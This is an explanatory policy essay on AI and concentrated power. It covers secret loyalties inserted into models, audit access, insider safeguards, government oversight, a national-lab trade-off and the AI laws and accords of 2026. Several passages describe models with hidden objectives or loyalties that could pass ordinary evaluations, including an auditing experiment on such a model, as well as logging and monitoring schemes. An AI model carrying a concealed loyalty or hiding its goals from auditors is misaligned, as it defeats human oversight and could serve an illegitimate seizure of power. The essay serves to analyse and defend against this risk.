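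The winning projects in the UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* include work on hospitals, telecom networks and self-driving cars. A few concern public institutions, such as one on AI agents in judicial decision-making and another on disinformation that could cause public disorder. No project title mentions coups, hidden loyalties or officials' control over AI. Research that makes AI more reliable for judges is useful to a democracy, but it wouldn't stop a government from ignoring court rulings.

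### Measures that can serve both aims

Several standard AI governance tools could also make a power grab harder. Most are aimed at criminals, foreign spies or misaligned AI, and would need additions to work against the people in charge.

A typical safety evaluation tests what a model can do and whether it refuses dangerous requests, so a model with a secret loyalty could pass. Davidson and colleagues would give auditors access to the model's internal workings and training data, as well as the training code and a detailed history of changes to it. Inserting a loyalty may require unusual techniques that are easier to spot in the code and its history. In a 2025 exercise that supports giving auditors deep access, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded,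 while the team that could only exchange messages with the model failed. However, the objective wasn't loyalty to a person, and the model's makers didn't use far more advanced AI to hide it.

Developers already try to stop outsiders from stealing models. Executives are harder to guard against because they may have, or demand, permission to do almost anything. Davidson and colleagues suggest dividing the stages of development among separate human teams, having several people review all code, and requiring joint approval before anyone uses a model without guardrails. Longview suggests digital fingerprints, which would show that nobody had altered a model since its training, but not that it was free of hidden loyalties to begin with. Fine-tuning, the further training that researchers do routinely, is particularly hard to control because it can produce a model that does not follow its rules.

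Companies usually publish safety information about a model when they release it, but a plotter might use a model that the company never releases. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to disclose who uses their internal systems, for what, and with how much computing power. Where the details must stay secret, developers would share them with staff, auditors, officials and legislators from all major parties, and publish a redacted version. Auditors would check that the redactions were justified.

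Model specifications usually forbid help with weapons or hacking. A rule that AI must follow the law would cover many kinds of coup, but inserting a secret loyalty into a model may not be illegal, so a specification has to forbid it separately. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should not help any group seize illegitimate power, even if Anthropic asks. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, but the company says some specialised models fall outside it, and these may include the models most useful for a coup.

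Even a well-written specification is hard to enforce because the early steps of a power grab can look like ordinary lobbying or security work. Davidson and colleagues recommend that companies log how people use their models and look for patterns across many sessions. They also want testers to try to obtain an unguarded model and to insert a loyalty into a model, under conditions as realistic as possible. The logs would contain valuable political intelligence, so a company would need to prevent its own executives from searching them freely.

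### Who gets access to dangerous capabilities

Developers restrict access to dangerous capabilities to keep them from criminals and terrorists. This also widens the gap between insiders and everyone else. 80,000 Hours accepts that catastrophic misuse would be much less likely if only one organisation had access, but Davidson and colleagues think that arrangement is the most important one to avoid. They think it could be safe for nobody to have access, but only if the guardrails are impossible to bypass. Otherwise, the first person to bypass them would be the only one with the capability.

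Davidson and colleagues would share different capabilities with different groups:

| Capability | Who should have it |
|---|---|
| Military research | Few users, with several government bodies overseeing them |
| Hacking | At first, only people securing critical systems, under close monitoring |
| AI research | The developer's staff and auditors |
| Strategy | The public where possible; otherwise staff, board members, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |

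This division is sensible but may be hard to apply to a general-purpose model that has all four capabilities. The developer would need safeguards that reliably stopped members of the public from using the model to hack but let them use it to plan an election campaign. 80,000 Hours argues that wider access needn't increase catastrophic misuse if the safeguards are good enough. Until they are, sharing a model means accepting more of one risk to reduce the other.

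### Government oversight can strengthen officials

A government that inspects AI companies can discover what a chief executive is hiding, but it also gains information and power that the public lacks. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary process for the government to examine the most advanced models before their public release. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that the framework was not public.

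In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organisations, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Center for American Progress, asked Trump to publish the framework. The letter, dated September 9, accepts that parts of the framework may need to stay secret, but warns that the process could give the government power to deny or restrict the public's access to a model. Secrecy may be reasonable for the details of a test, since a developer could otherwise train its model to pass. It is much harder to justify for the rules on who in government may use a model before the public does. Showing those rules to legislators from both parties would at least let the president's opponents see how much power he was gaining.

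The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would go further than inspection. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a company's development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Covering internal use is valuable because the government could then stop a chief executive from using an unreleased model. But the Commerce Secretary serves the president, who could use the same power to shut down a company that refused his demands. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon makes this a practical concern. Prompt court review, a short time limit and a duty to notify Congress would make such orders harder to abuse.

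State governments are another possible check on both companies and federal officials, because a president can't dismiss a state attorney general. The FRONTIER Act originally barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas including outside audits. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one of the act's sponsors, Democrat Lori Trahan, released an outline on November 19 that would preserve more protective state laws. She hasn't published the full text, and her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, hasn't endorsed the changes.

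Industry groups want a single national standard because they say conflicting state rules are costly, especially for small companies. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade group, asking for a "harmonized national approach". His objection is reasonable for consumer rules that cover thousands of businesses. It is weaker against state laws on the most advanced models, because those laws place their heaviest duties only on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. That could satisfy both sides on the content of the rules, but keeping state enforcement would still matter if the federal government became the threat.

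### Testing a single national project

The trade-off is sharpest in proposals to merge advanced AI development into one government project. For example, Congress could combine the leading American companies into a national laboratory under a director appointed by the president.

Merging American AI companies into one laboratory could reduce accidents and misuse in some ways. The laboratory would have no domestic competitors, so it would have less reason to neglect safety in order to release a model first. It could also afford better protection against foreign spies, and terrorists would have fewer places from which to steal a model. However, the merger wouldn't end competition with China and might intensify it. The government and armed forces would also depend on one supplier, so a single flaw could affect all of their AI systems at once.

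On balance, the laboratory might well pass this first test, particularly if other countries agreed to slow down too.

It does much worse at preventing abuse of power, for much the same reasons as the fictional Project Prometheus. One person could control access to the best models, and outsiders could not reliably audit them for secret loyalties. Without competitors, the laboratory would also have little commercial reason to share its models. If it used its own AI for audits, the auditing system might share the loyalty of the systems it checked. If the president could dismiss the director at will, White House oversight would protect against a disloyal director but not a disloyal president.

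Davidson and colleagues propose several changes for a government that centralises AI development anyway. They prefer a partnership with private companies to nationalisation, and would let several organisations sell access to the models. Legislators, courts and ideally allied countries would oversee the project, and no official could make major decisions alone. These changes would remove several of the easiest routes to a power grab, but they wouldn't replace the independent developers whose own advanced AI could reveal what the project was hiding.

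Invented figures can show what the decision depends on. If each of four companies independently has a 3 percent chance of causing a catastrophic accident, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97⁴, or about 11.5 percent. The last column gives the break-even point, which is the fall in accident risk divided by the rise in the risk of a power grab.

| Arrangement | Chance of accident | Chance of power grab | Merging is better if a power grab is less than this many times as bad as an accident |
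|---|---|---|---|
| Four companies | 11.5% | 2% | n/a |
| National laboratory | 4% | 8% | 1.2 |
| National laboratory with strong checks | 4% | 4% | 3.7 |
| National laboratory, still racing with another country | 9% | 8% | 0.4 |

On these figures, strong checks make merging much easier to justify, but merging loses most of its benefit if the race continues abroad. Before merging, a government should therefore have the checks in place and be able to show that centralising would slow the race. 80,000 Hours also points out that domestic rules, international agreements and technical research could reduce accidents without concentrating power. If those would work nearly as well, merging isn't worth the risk.

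### The laws and agreements of 2026

The same two tests can be applied to what governments adopted or considered in 2026.

| Measure | State in early December 2026 | Whom it checks | Whom it leaves largely unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | In force; the act dates the main enforcement powers from August 2, 2026 | Developers that supply the EU, including American ones | Armed forces and security agencies; some models that companies keep for themselves |
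| Illinois' Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Signed July 6; first duties begin January 1, 2027, audits January 1, 2028 | Large developers | Governments; executives with an obedient model |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary; first target date December 31, 2026 | Models that behave unexpectedly; executives, if board members are independent | The administration; companies that didn't sign |
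| FRONTIER Act | Bill, under revision | Developers | The president and Commerce Secretary, unless courts or Congress intervene |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill | Developers of the most advanced AI | Whoever controls the proposed federal agency |

The EU's powers are the strongest of those already in force. The European Commission can demand documents, test a model, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes serious effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole, so it covers some threats to democracy. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation.

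The Commission is also independent of the US president, which makes it a useful second check on American developers. But withdrawing a model from the European market wouldn't stop an American agency from using it. The act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, the areas where a coup would be most dangerous.

Illinois gives auditors a larger role than other US states do. New York requires one independent audit when a developer becomes large enough to qualify, but Illinois will require one every year. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) says that state officials will receive the full reports and the public will see redacted summaries. Two other provisions address risks similar to those that concern coup researchers. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) says that developers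 must explain how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes by insiders, and how they manage catastrophic risks from their own use of their models. According to Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from this internal use.

Each provision has a gap. A change to the weights may not count as unauthorised if the chief executive authorises it. As in California, catastrophic risk means mass casualties or major property damage, so using a model to plan an election fraud might not qualify. The auditors will check whether a company complies with a safety framework it wrote itself, so they may have no reason to look for a secret loyalty unless the framework mentions one. Illinois could fix much of this by requiring frameworks to cover secret loyalties and to treat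 executives like any other insider. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that some in the industry already object that auditors will have to make highly subjective judgements, and a broader mandate would strengthen that complaint.

Six companies signed the White House accord of September 29: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes four layers of control: monitoring during training and use, an internal team to check the monitoring, an external auditor, and an independent board committee. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

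CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, at a December 3 meeting with administration officials, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31. They also committed to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, and will aim to have their board committees meet by then. The controls are a response to the summer's AI hacking incidents and are meant to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. They might not detect a model that did exactly what an executive told it to.

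The board committee could check executives, but only if directors can resist pressure. In November, Nvidia's board said it didn't intend to bring back Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive during a scandal. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the board reinstated him within a week, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors. The directors may also have had business reasons. Still, a board that changes its chief executive after pressure from the White House is unlikely to do much to stop a president who wants something from the company's AI.

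The accord places no limits on how the government uses AI. Trump's Super Intelligence Force, announced on October 4, could recommend some in its report, which is due by about February 1, 2027. RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) says the Force has commissioned a study of three areas, including "model control and accountability". But the director of national intelligence chairs the Force and its other leaders are also Trump appointees, so they would be investigating how to restrain the administration they work for.

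Proposals to slow AI development could concentrate access to the most capable systems. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. A pause would give courts and legislators time to adapt, and could stop one developer from gaining an overwhelming lead. But if military projects were exempt, officials could end up as the only people with the most capable AI. If development resumed while the ban on release remained, people inside AI companies would have the same exclusive access.

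Companies could also agree among themselves to slow down, but Crowell & Moring notes that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over alleged coordination to "pace" development. The suits may obstruct a useful safety measure. But a private agreement would let a few executives decide how quickly everyone gets a powerful technology, and voters couldn't replace them if they decided badly. Congress could set a pace openly, subject to court review, although agreement will be difficult. Democrats will have 56 senators in January, four short of the 60 needed to pass most bills, and Trump could veto any bill that passes.

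Crowell & Moring report that Representative Ro Khanna plans to introduce a bill that would set criminal penalties for AI company employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable technical safeguards. If the final text covers chief executives, it would give them a personal reason to leave the safeguards alone. But federal prosecutors answer to the attorney general, whom the president can dismiss, so the penalties would only weakly deter an executive working with the president.
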